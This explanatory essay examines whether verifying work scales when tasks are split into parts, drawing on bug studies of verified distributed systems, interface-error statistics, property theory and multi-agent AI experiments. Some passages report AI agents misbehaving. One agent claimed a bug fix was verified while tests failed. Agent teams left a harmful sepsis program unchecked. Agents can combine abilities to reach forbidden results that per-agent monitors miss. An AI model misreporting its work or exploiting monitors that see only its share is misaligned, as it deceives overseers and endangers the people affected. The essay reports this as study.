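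On each of two benchmarks, Wang and colleagues tested five models with three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it. On hard programming problems, agents solved 58% with the passing workflows and 43% with the failing ones. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. Six workflows per benchmark is a small sample, and carefully written workflows may both pass more often and work better for other reasons. Even with passing workflows, agents failed on about 42% of the programming problems. In one such run, the agent treated a bug fix as verified while tests were still failing, so the step had not met its contract.

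Many of the faults that Lean4Agent found involved information that the ordinary conditions on each step did not cover. Of 40 workflows for the questions about AI papers, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 failed when Wang and colleagues removed the conditions on the workflow as a whole, such as which earlier parts of the conversation a step may see. In one workflow, the agent judged the options of a multiple-choice question one at a time and could see its earlier judgements, so its opinion of one option could influence its judgement of the next. The conversation history was part of the interface between those steps, and a contract that covered only their named inputs and outputs would not have covered it.

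Both tools need the workflow in advance. If the graph changes during a run, Agentproof has to check it again, and Dantas and colleagues note that most deployed agents make their plans as they go. They suggest giving each segment of a long plan an assume–guarantee contract, but say that how to combine these contracts is an open problem when the segments are generated during the run. A person or the agent itself would also have to write each contract during the run, and a contract that was too weak would let bad work through. Dantas and colleagues also suggest verifying templates in advance, so that the proof for a template covers any plan that fits it. This would limit the agent to the kinds of plan that someone had anticipated.

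## Do the errors lie inside the parts or between them?

The three views first disagree about where errors occur in large pieces of work. Local checks can catch nearly all errors if the errors are inside the parts, but not if many are at interfaces whose contracts are missing or wrong.

### Three verified systems

Some of the clearest evidence comes from distributed systems whose core already had a machine-checked proof of correctness. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together as one service. The computers exchange messages according to a *protocol*, a set of rules meant to keep the data consistent even when one of them crashes. Such protocols are very hard to program correctly. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems,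 IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols:

| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The *shim layer* is a thin layer of ordinary code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

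The specification bug in IronFleet concerned duplicate requests. Applications generally expect such a system to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet's code did so, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the duplicate filter, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never understood the specification to include this guarantee, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear.

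Two of the bugs in the tools were serious mainly because they occurred together. IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit prover (the program that searches for proofs) with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. The crash alone would have been only a nuisance, but the tool that ran the prover stopped reading its output before the crash message and so reported that every program had passed, including one that asserted a falsehood.

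### A duplicated packet in Chapar

Chapar stores data on several servers and promises *causal consistency*, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues broke this promise with a short sequence of events:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name "key", then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name "key-effect".
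3. The network delivers A's first update a second time to the server that client C uses. The server applies it again, so "NA" overwrites "Request".
4. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA". It can see the reply but not the request that caused it.

Before applying an update, the server did check that it had already applied every earlier update on which that update depended. An old update always passes this check, because the server applied everything it depends on long ago.

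MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, traces the bug to the proof's assumption that the network never duplicates packets. Chapar's servers sent their updates by UDP, a simple method of sending data that can duplicate or lose packets. The developers correctly answered that causal consistency holds whenever the network behaves as the proof assumes. UDP also worked as designed. Each side of the interface would have passed its own check, even though the assumption connecting them was false.

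### A few hundred lines

People who expect the effort of checking to grow faster than the task can point out that all 16 bugs escaped proofs far stricter than any check an AI agent's work is likely to get. People who expect it to grow almost linearly can reply that the bugs were in the specification, the shim layer and the auxiliary tools, which usually came to a few hundred lines in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

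The shim layer is small, so it is easy to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK that tests it without the verified code. PK duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts writes to the disk and makes the operating system return errors. It also breaks programs on purpose to check whether the verifier detects the fault. PK detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but they had developed it from those same bugs, so this result doesn't show how many new ones it would find.

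One of the three errors it missed fits neither answer neatly. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed while listing the requests the other had missed. The function that crashed came from verified code, and the proof was right about the list it computed. But the proof did not cover memory, and whether there is enough memory does not depend on any one part alone.

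IronFleet had no bugs in its shim layer and the fewest unverified components, which suggests that verifying more of a system can reduce errors between its parts. The MIT notes expect that verifying everything, including the operating system and the tools, would expose the remaining mismatches but take an enormous amount of work. They suggest an option that takes less work, which is to place the boundary between verified and unverified parts where the interface is narrow and the assumptions are simple.

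### What local checks leave behind

The proofs had already removed the errors inside the protocols, so the 16 bugs that remained had to be somewhere else. They therefore don't show that errors mostly occur between parts. Whenever people check parts before joining them, they skew the remaining errors in the same way, though to a lesser degree.

As an invented example, suppose a project starts with 1,000 errors, 800 inside parts and 200 at interfaces, and local checks catch none of the 200.

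| Share of inside errors that local checks catch | Inside errors left | Interface errors left | Interface share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 80% | 160 | 200 | 56% |
| 95% | 40 | 200 | 83% |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 100% |

In the table, the interface share rises from 20% to 100% even though the number of interface errors stays at 200. A high share can therefore be a sign that local checks work well. However good they become, though, local checks alone can't bring the total number of errors below 200.

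For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without proofs. All four had protocol bugs, so the proofs had prevented a kind of bug that occurs in practice. But protocol bugs made up only 12 of the 555 reports, compared with 230 in the storage code and 160 in the management tools. They warn against comparing these totals with those for the verified systems, which are much smaller and have far fewer users. Still, verifying the hardest part of a system seems to leave most of its ordinary bugs in place, and many of those could be inside unverified parts.

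### Counts from ordinary projects

Engineers have counted interface errors in conventional software since at least the 1980s. In *Software Errors and Complexity*, Basili and Perricone (1982) classified 215 errors in a 90,000-line program for planning satellite missions. They counted an error as an interface error if it involved something a module used from outside itself, such as a wrong call to another module or a wrong declaration of shared memory. Interface errors were the largest class, at 39%.

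Yet 89% of all the mistakes could be corrected by changing one module (counting a mistake repeated in several places as one). Even if every mistake that spanned modules was an interface error, about a third of the interface errors could still be fixed in a single module. Those errors are easy to fix, but someone looking only at that module might not have noticed them.

The result also depends on how well the programmers know the problem. This program was a new kind of application for its developers, and its requirements kept changing. Basili and Perricone compare it with a more typical project from the same organisation, where the developers had experience and the requirements were more stable. Most errors in that project were design errors that each involved a single component.

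*Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) reports a survey of the AT&T engineers who had fixed faults in one release of a system with more than a million lines of code. About 49% of the design and coding faults were interface faults. These took 56% of the repair effort, or about a third more effort per fault than the others. Perry and Stieg say that an earlier study by Perry and Evangelist, updated in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*, had put the share at 68% for a large real-time system.

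These percentages are rough. Perry and Stieg could not disclose the number of faults, about a third of the questionnaires never came back, and they assigned whole categories of fault to one side or the other. More importantly, their data begin with the testing phase, after the engineers had reviewed the code and tested the units, and nobody recorded the faults found in those earlier checks. The 49% therefore covers only faults that local checks had missed, as in the table above, and the share among all the programmers' mistakes could well be lower.

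The engineers also chose what they thought was the best way to prevent each fault. For interface faults, they chose formal interface specifications only about 11% of the time. They could give just one answer, and walking through the application with colleagues was the most popular choice overall. Even so, the low figure is a reason not to assume that written contracts would have prevented most of these faults.

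Studies of spacecraft software found a similar pattern. The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarises a 1993 study by Robyn Lutz of 209 safety-related errors, 87 from the Voyager probes and 122 from Galileo, found during integration and system testing. About half were in functions that were present but behaved incorrectly, and interface faults were one of three groups that made up the rest. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them, often between the programmers and the systems engineers. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) describes a 1991 study of four products. Two of the main patterns of error in that study came from misunderstood interfaces, and two from misunderstandings of what the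 system or a module was supposed to do.

In ordinary projects, roughly 40% to 70% of recorded errors involve an interface, depending on the project, the definition and the stage at which counting starts. Local checks without contracts are therefore not enough, but errors inside parts are still too common to treat as a side issue.

### Smaller parts, more joins

Basili and Perricone found that larger modules had fewer errors per line, the opposite of what they expected. Modules of up to 50 executable lines had 16.0 errors per thousand lines, while modules of more than 200 had 6.4. Their most plausible explanation is that interface errors are spread evenly over modules of every size, so shorter modules have more of them per line.

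If that is right, cutting work into very small pieces makes each piece easier to check but creates more interfaces, and so more interface errors. MAKER's puzzle, Towers of Hanoi, didn't show this problem because its interface was a list of disks that was the same at every step. Basili and Perricone also offer other explanations. Programmers may have taken more care with the large modules, or tests may not yet have found all the errors in them. Data from a single 1970s program isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

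### A contract that nobody enforced

NASA's loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 is the best-known example of an integration error. As with the online shop's confusion of euros and cents, two programs used different units. One reported the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds and the other read the numbers as newton-seconds, which made them wrong by a factor of about 4.45.

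The project did have a contract. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, notes that the orbiter had both a software interface specification and a well-defined testing process. The specification called for newton-seconds. An engineer with that document could have found the error by checking the first program alone, without knowing how the second worked.

The orbiter and Chapar therefore failed in different ways, although both count as interface errors. The orbiter's contract was right, and a local check against it would have been enough. Chapar's contract included a guarantee that the network did not provide, so checking the protocol against it would not have helped. Statistics on interface errors seldom separate these cases, but they take very different amounts of work to catch. An ignored contract needs one more local check per part, whereas a false one requires someone to test the assumption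 itself, usually by running the parts together.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

When the parts run together, there can be too many combinations to test. A system with 100 on/off settings has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about a million trillion trillion. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined how many conditions had to coincide to trigger failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Usually one or two were enough, and no failure needed more than six.

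If failures need only two conditions, it is enough for the tests to include every *pair* of settings at least once. Suppose a customer of the online shop can pay by card or voucher, in euros or dollars, and have the goods posted or collect them. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Payment | Currency | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Card | Euros | Post |
| 2 | Card | Dollars | Collection |
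| 3 | Voucher | Euros | Collection |
| 4 | Voucher | Dollars | Post |

If vouchers fail whenever the currency is dollars, test 4 will reveal it. If vouchers and collection don't work together, test 3 will.

The saving grows quickly because each test covers one combination for every pair of factors at the same time. Suppose there are *n* factors with two settings each. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of factors and four ways to set each pair, which makes 2*n*(*n* − 1) combinations to cover. A test with random settings includes any one of them with probability 1/4, so *N* random tests all miss it with probability (3/4)ᴺ. The expected number of combinations that *N* tests miss is

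2*n*(*n* − 1) × (3/4)ᴺ

Once this falls below 1, at least one set of *N* tests must miss nothing, because otherwise the average would be 1 or more. The necessary *N* is therefore at most about

ln(2*n*(*n* − 1)) / ln(4/3)

which grows with the logarithm of *n*. The same argument works for trios, with eight settings each and 7/8 in place of 3/4. It gives these numbers of tests, and carefully designed sets need fewer:

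| Factors | Pairs of factors | Tests that suffice for pairs | Trios of factors | Tests that suffice for trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 19 | 120 | 52 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 35 | 161,700 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 51 | 166,167,000 | 158 |

Covering every combination of six factors out of 100 takes about 1,600 tests by the same method, which is a lot but feasible for a machine.

This undermines the simple model in which every pair of parts that can interact needs its own check. The number of tests need not grow quadratically even when the number of interactions does. Each test has to run the whole system, but if a run takes time proportional to the system's size, the total time still grows as *n* ln *n*, which is nearly linear and the same rate as MAKER's votes.

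According to Kuhn and colleagues, the method requires factors with a small number of distinct settings and software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Chapar's bug does not meet the second requirement. A duplicated packet does harm only if it arrives after a later update to the same data, so a test that merely switches duplication on could easily miss the bug. Someone also has to think of including duplicated packets as a factor, and Chapar's proof had left them out. Every test also needs a known correct result for comparison, which is easy to supply for a payment but hard for a design or a research report.

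### Testing the whole with one simple rule

Some systems can be checked against a single rule about the whole instead of thousands of known results. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, should make every server apply the same commands in the same order. In 2026, Lim and two colleagues at Antithesis reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested. Antithesis sells the testing platform they used, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the report describes three of the bugs in enough detail for others to examine.

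In the test, a client sent random data to three servers while the platform disrupted the network between them. Each server kept a running fingerprint of the commands it had applied, and the fingerprints should match after the same number of commands. In one run, all three matched after 243 commands, but then one server applied a different 244th command from the other two.

Lim and colleagues traced failures of this kind in HashiCorp Raft, a widely used implementation, to an optimisation. The original description of Raft assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts the next. HashiCorp's version handles "heartbeats", the short messages a leader sends to show that it is still active, separately and immediately. A heartbeat from a new leader can therefore arrive while the old leader is partway through recording a command. The old leader then wrongly labels its command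 as belonging to the new leader's period in charge, and servers can end up with different commands in the same position.

Whether this error is inside a part or between parts depends on what counts as a part. If each server is a part, the error is inside one. If each thread (one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs at once) is a part, the error is between two threads that change the same variable. Any statistic on interface errors also depends on this choice, since someone who divides the work into larger parts will count fewer interface errors.

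One of the other bugs is clearly local. Raft's description requires a server to discard its old log in a certain situation, and HashiCorp's code did not do so. A reviewer could have caught this by comparing the function with the description. Lim concludes that formal methods alone cannot ensure that software works, because people verify the model and then write the program separately. That is a fair conclusion about these implementations, but Verdi's proof covers the code that implements the protocol, and Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in that code.

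### Errors between AI agents

When several AI agents share a task, the messages between them are interfaces, usually written in ordinary English with no formal specification of what they must contain. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such teams into 14 types in three groups: flaws in the design of the system and its instructions, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Roughly a third of the failures were misalignment between agents, which includes withholding information another agent needs, ignoring what another agent has said, and guessing when they should have asked.

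A third is close to the 39% that Basili and Perricone found, but the two figures measure different things. Some of the design flaws also concern interfaces, such as an agent losing track of the earlier conversation, so the true share could be higher. The agents were also much weaker than current ones, and better models may not reduce every type of failure equally.

Other evidence on agents is mixed. Siu and colleagues tested agents on chains of desktop tasks, and most of the failed runs they sampled had a wrong value or format in a file, which is an error inside a single task. Wang and colleagues checked workflows with Lean, and 13 of the 21 that failed violated only conditions on the workflow as a whole. The desktop chains left out pairs of tasks that interfere with each other, while the workflows passed a growing conversation from step to step. Much of the difference may therefore come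 from how much the steps could affect one another, as one would expect on the third view.

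## Which properties of the whole can be checked part by part?

How much can go wrong between the parts also depends on the property being checked. An engineer who examines one module at a time can show that the online shop never charges an order twice, but not that customers' addresses stay secret. The table starts with the properties that are easiest to check part by part.

| Property | Example in the online shop | What splitting it takes |
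|---|---|---|
| Safety | The shop never charges an order twice | An invariant that every step preserves |
| Liveness | Every paid order eventually ships | A measure of progress, and no circular waiting |
| Limit on a total | Checkout takes at most three seconds | An allowance for each part |
| Secrecy | Outsiders learn nothing about addresses | Comparing several runs, and a definition that still holds when parts are joined |
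| Coherence | The shop feels like a single design | A specification, which nobody has agreed on |

### Bad events and good events

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. A safety property rules out some bad event. A run that violates it does so at a particular moment, and nothing later in the run can repair the violation.

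It is therefore enough to show that no step can break the property. Suppose the shop marks each order as unpaid or paid, and only the payment module can charge cards or change the mark. The invariant is that an unpaid order has no charges and a paid order has exactly one. The payment module preserves it by charging only unpaid orders and marking them as paid in the same step. For every other module, a reviewer only has to confirm that it doesn't charge cards or change the mark. Each new module adds one such check, so the work grows linearly with the number of modules.

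A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, because any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. For example, a paid order that has not shipped after a year does not refute "every paid order eventually ships", because it could still ship later. Adding a deadline makes this a safety property. "Every paid order ships within three days" is refuted if a paid order has not shipped by the end of the third day.

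Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, an agent that must deliver a correct report must never deliver an incorrect report (safety) and must eventually deliver a report (liveness). An agent that does nothing meets the safety requirement, so blocking forbidden actions, as the monitor did in the experiment Dantas and colleagues describe, cannot by itself get a task finished.

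Proving liveness usually requires finding a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. In Abadi and Lamport's program for finding the greatest common divisor, each subtraction lowers the sum of the two numbers. Starting from 18 and 12, the sum goes from 30 to 18 to 12. Both numbers stay positive, so the subtractions must end. Each step can be checked separately, but the proof also assumes that some process always takes the next step, and whether one does can depend on all the parts.

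### Two processes that wait for each other

Suppose the shop's sales process reserves the stock record, then the payment record, updates both and releases them. The refund process does the same but reserves the payment record first. While one process has a record reserved, the other has to wait for it. Each process works correctly by itself, but together they can do this:

1. The sales process reserves the stock record.
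2. The refund process reserves the payment record.
3. The sales process waits for the payment record.
4. The refund process waits for the stock record.

Neither process can ever continue. This is a *deadlock*, which Edsger Dijkstra called a "deadly embrace" in his lecture notes, *Cooperating sequential processes*. Alpern and Schneider classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property because it fails at an identifiable point, which here is the fourth step. The deadlock also violates liveness, because the sale and the refund never finish.

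Processes can't end up waiting for one another in a circle if the shop numbers all its records and requires every process to reserve them in increasing order. In such a circle, each process would hold a record and be waiting for a higher-numbered one held by the next process. The numbers would have to rise all the way round and still end where they began, which is impossible. Choosing the rule takes knowledge of the whole system, but a reviewer can then check each process against it separately.

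### Why secrecy takes more than one run

Suppose an outsider asks the shop how long a certain order will take, and the shop answers "seven days". Nobody can tell from this run alone whether the answer reveals anything about the customer's address. It reveals nothing if orders to every address take seven days, but if only orders to islands take that long, it reveals that the address is on an island.

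*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce. One example is *noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs not affect what outsiders observe.

Some hyperproperties can be turned into ordinary safety properties. If two runs are enough to expose any violation, an engineer can place two copies of the system side by side, give them the same public inputs but different secrets, and look for an invariant that ensures their public outputs match. The check is larger because it must cover pairs of states instead of single states. Some properties need more copies. For example, if a system splits a secret into ten shares and reveals one per run, it takes ten runs to see that the whole secret has leaked.

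Secrecy also complicates the usual division of work, in which one person writes a loose specification and another fills in the details. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a specification allows a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the specification satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A program that always outputs the secret bit has only runs that the specification allows, but it reveals the secret. This cannot happen with a safety property, because removing allowed runs never adds a bad one.

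### Two components that leak only together

Suppose the shop wants to hide the digit 7. It draws a random digit, 5, and adds the two to get 12. One module publishes the last digit of the sum, 2, and another publishes the random digit, 5. Each module passes a check for secrecy because its published digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, whatever the secret is. But anyone who sees both digits can subtract 5 from 2, add 10 because the result is negative, and recover the 7. The checks miss this because neither covers the shared random digit, which is part of the interface between the modules.

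Components can also leak together when they share no random numbers. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) analyses two components that process secret messages and pass them on. When a component receives a public request to cancel and has no secret message in progress, it replies "nothing to cancel" half the time. Suppose each component is fast enough that, by itself, it always finishes with any secret message before a request arrives. It then gives this reply half the time whatever the secret users do, so it reveals nothing.

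Now connect the components in a loop, so that each sends its secret messages to the other. A message that enters the loop never leaves, and one of the components is always busy with it:

| Who replies "nothing to cancel" | No secret message | Secret message in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first component | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second component | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

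An outsider who gets the reply from both components knows there is no secret message. A malicious program inside the system can therefore send signals out by starting or withholding messages. McLean puts the leak at about a sixth of a bit per signal, so leaking a 128-bit encryption key would take roughly 800 signals.

The loop causes the problem. McLean proves that the secrecy property in this example, a version of noninterference, still holds when components form a chain, each passing its output to the next. It can fail when a later component sends something back to an earlier one. This supports the third view of how much work checking takes, since the same components need different checks depending on how they connect.

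### Definitions that hold after joining

Stricter definitions of secrecy avoid this problem. McLean proposes *separability*, which requires that any public behaviour of the system be possible alongside any secret behaviour. If each component is separable, so is the system made by connecting them in a chain or a loop. However, public events in a separable system cannot affect secret ones, so such a system could not, for example, record public activity in an audit file and send that file out over a secret channel.

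Ran Canetti's *universal composability*, introduced in 2001, does something similar for cryptographic protocols. It compares a protocol with an ideal version in which a fully trusted third party does the work. The protocol is secure if no surrounding system can distinguish the two, even when other protocols are running at the same time. Engineers can therefore prove a larger system secure using the simple ideal version, then substitute the real protocol without repeating the proof.

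Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved in 2001 that two parties cannot meet this standard even for *commitment*, the digital equivalent of putting a bid in a sealed envelope, unless they have a trusted setup, such as a random string that both accept. Secrecy can therefore be checked part by part, but usually only if the designers planned for it and accepted the restrictions.

### Delay, cost and accumulated risk

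We can split a limit on a total by giving each part an allowance. If the shop's ten-part checkout must take at most three seconds, each part can have 0.3 seconds. If every part passes, the checkout meets its limit, but these checks can also reject a checkout that is fast enough. Nine parts that take 0.1 seconds and one that takes 0.5 take 1.4 seconds in total, yet the slow part fails its check. Clarkson and Schneider classify a maximum response time for each run as a safety property, whereas a limit on the average over all runs is a hyperproperty.

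Risk is harder to check part by part. Suppose a task has 100 parts and may fail at most 1% of the time. Allowing each part a 0.01% chance of failure is enough even if failures are correlated, because the chance that at least one part fails is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. But showing with 95% confidence that a part fails at most once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or 3 million tests for all 100 parts. With 200 parts, each allowance is half as large and needs twice as many tests, so the total is 12 million. The total grows with the square of the number of parts, even if the parts never interact.

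Testing the whole task takes much less testing here. About 300 complete runs without a failure support the same 1% limit, which means running parts only 30,000 times for a task with 100 parts, or 60,000 times for one with 200. This works only if someone can run the whole task repeatedly and recognise a failure. A proof or other exact check of each part also avoids the quadratic growth in testing.

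Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what AI agents do with a shared budget when nobody sets allowances. Between 4 and 16 researchers needed to run jobs overnight on a budget of tokens too small for all of them. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. Either one agent served all the researchers, or each researcher had a separate agent that knew only how important that researcher's jobs were. The scores are the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result, averaged over 25 scenarios:

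| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without messages | 7% | 2% |

The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent told to rank the jobs by value raised the performance of teams of four and eight above that of the single agent, but did not do so for teams of sixteen.

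In a related test, four agents competed for limited testing time to get their code changes accepted before a deadline. The teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value, while a single agent achieved just over 90%. The teams reached 97% when every agent knew the manager's order of priority and a lead agent began by dropping the lowest-priority change. This suggests that the agents could do the work but had no shared way to decide whose changes mattered most.

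### Designs that nobody has specified

Every method so far starts with a statement of the property to be checked, but there is no agreed statement of what makes a design coherent. Fred Brooks called this coherence "conceptual integrity" in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) and considered it the most important quality of a system. The shop would lack it if the basket showed prices with tax and the refund page showed them without. Each page would be correct, but together they would confuse customers.

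Comparing every pair of 30 pages for consistency takes 435 comparisons. A shared style guide reduces this to 30, because each page can be checked against the guide instead of against the other pages. But the guide covers only the inconsistencies its writers anticipated, and pages that follow every rule may still not form a design that makes sense as a whole.

### When every part works as specified

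In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues more broadly that safety, in the everyday sense of avoiding accidents, is a property of a system and not of its components, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as touchdown and shut down the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, and the software met its written requirements.

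A better contract would have required the software to ignore signals from before the final descent, and a local check could then have caught the fault. This is compatible with Leveson's point that nobody could have found this requirement by studying the software alone. Her method starts with the accidents to be avoided and works out what each component must do to prevent them.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes a minimal case for AI agents. If a forbidden result requires two abilities and two agents each have a different one, they can reach it together but not alone. For example, one agent might be able to read customers' addresses and the other to send email. Spera concludes that checking components cannot guarantee the safety of the system. But the paper also gives an algorithm that finds everything a group of agents can do together, in time roughly proportional to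 the length of the list of rules for combining abilities. Checking the whole system therefore takes little computation if someone can write that list.

In practice, the people monitoring the agents may not see the whole computation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that agents may belong to different parties, each with a monitor that sees only its own agent's share of a dangerous computation.

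### One manager and eight coders

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) measured how dividing work among agents affects the safety of the result. It compared a single agent with a team of nine that used the same model. The team's manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each coder.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. This was impossible, because meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents favoured. The other job involved a news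 recommender, which had to balance views against misinformation.

The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than a single agent. The scores are the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
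| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so results on one task are a poor predictor of results on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap on sepsis, but only 16% on news, which is not statistically significant. Even the sepsis figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the experiment did not control them. The AI model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

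Neither a group chat nor having reviewers approve each module reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any module. Across the five models, teams using this remedy caught 32 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than ordinary teams did, while a single agent caught 24 points more. On news, the gains were 8.5 points for the remedy and 12.4 for the single agent. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

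The remedy adds one check of the whole per project, rather than one for every pair of modules. Paliskara and colleagues found that rules for individual agents are sometimes enough. In a simulated clinic, each patient had an agent, and getting an urgent appointment meant moving another patient's. Teams of Opus 5 agents booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the other in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. Adding three instructions, including one to book before ending the call, raised the teams' success rate to 95.3%.

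In another test, agents shared a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of the completed team runs, but had the message in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed attempts with software that blocked checkout while messages were unread. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the block. "Never check out with unread messages" is a safety property, and the software can enforce it at each checkout without any information about the rest of the order.

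## How costly are the contracts between parts to write?

Some contracts take one line to write, such as "never check out with unread messages", but most take more work. Someone has to work out what one part needs from another and state it strongly enough to be useful, but not so strongly that the other part can't meet it. Splitting a task saves work only if writing the contracts takes less effort than checking the whole task at once.

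### Contracts that a program finds by itself

For small systems, a program can find the contract. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated their rule for two components, in which M₁ ensures a property as long as M₂ satisfies an assumption A. A learning algorithm proposes an A, and a model checker tests it:

1. If M₁ can violate the property even when A holds, A is too weak. The model checker returns a sequence of actions that leads to the violation, and the algorithm changes A to rule it out.
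2. If M₂ does something that A forbids, the model checker tests whether this really makes M₁ violate the property. If so, it has found a bug. If not, A is too strict, and the algorithm loosens it.

The process always ends with either a proof or a bug. Păsăreanu and colleagues also kept contracts short by starting with a few of the actions in the interface and adding others only when necessary. In an example with a server and two clients, a contract that covered the whole interface had eight states, while one that left out the clients' requests and covered only the server's grants and the clients' cancellations had three.

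Their best result came from a model of software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for shared resources. They checked that a rover never drives and communicates at the same time.

| Users | States in the largest contract | Time, split | Time, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 s | 0.02 s |
| 3 | 8 | 4.8 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 10 | 13.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 12 | 35 s | 28 s |
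| 6 | 14 | 92 s | ran out of memory |

With six users, only the split check finished. With five or fewer, it was slower than checking the whole system because the program spent so much time finding the contracts. The contracts grew by only two states per user, but each extra user multiplied the time for the split check by between 2.6 and 3. That growth is still exponential, though slower than when checking the whole system.

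The same method did much worse on a model of a graphical interface called Chiron. One property it checked was that the interface tells its drawing components about an event only after receiving that event. With three or more drawing components, the split check reached its 30-minute limit, while checking the whole system took at most 1.5 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues had separated every component from the others. When they divided the system into two groups instead, a three-state contract was enough, and the split check of the largest version took 18 seconds. They chose this property because earlier work had shown it was hard to check by splitting, so it isn't typical.

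### Why cheaper checks reach only slightly larger systems

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, compared splitting with whole-system checking more systematically. They tried every way of dividing each system's components into two groups, using two verifiers, and then made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated components. Splitting could verify a larger system than whole-system checking in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger. They had already found this in a preliminary 2006 study and concluded that it cast doubt on the usefulness of assume–guarantee reasoning.

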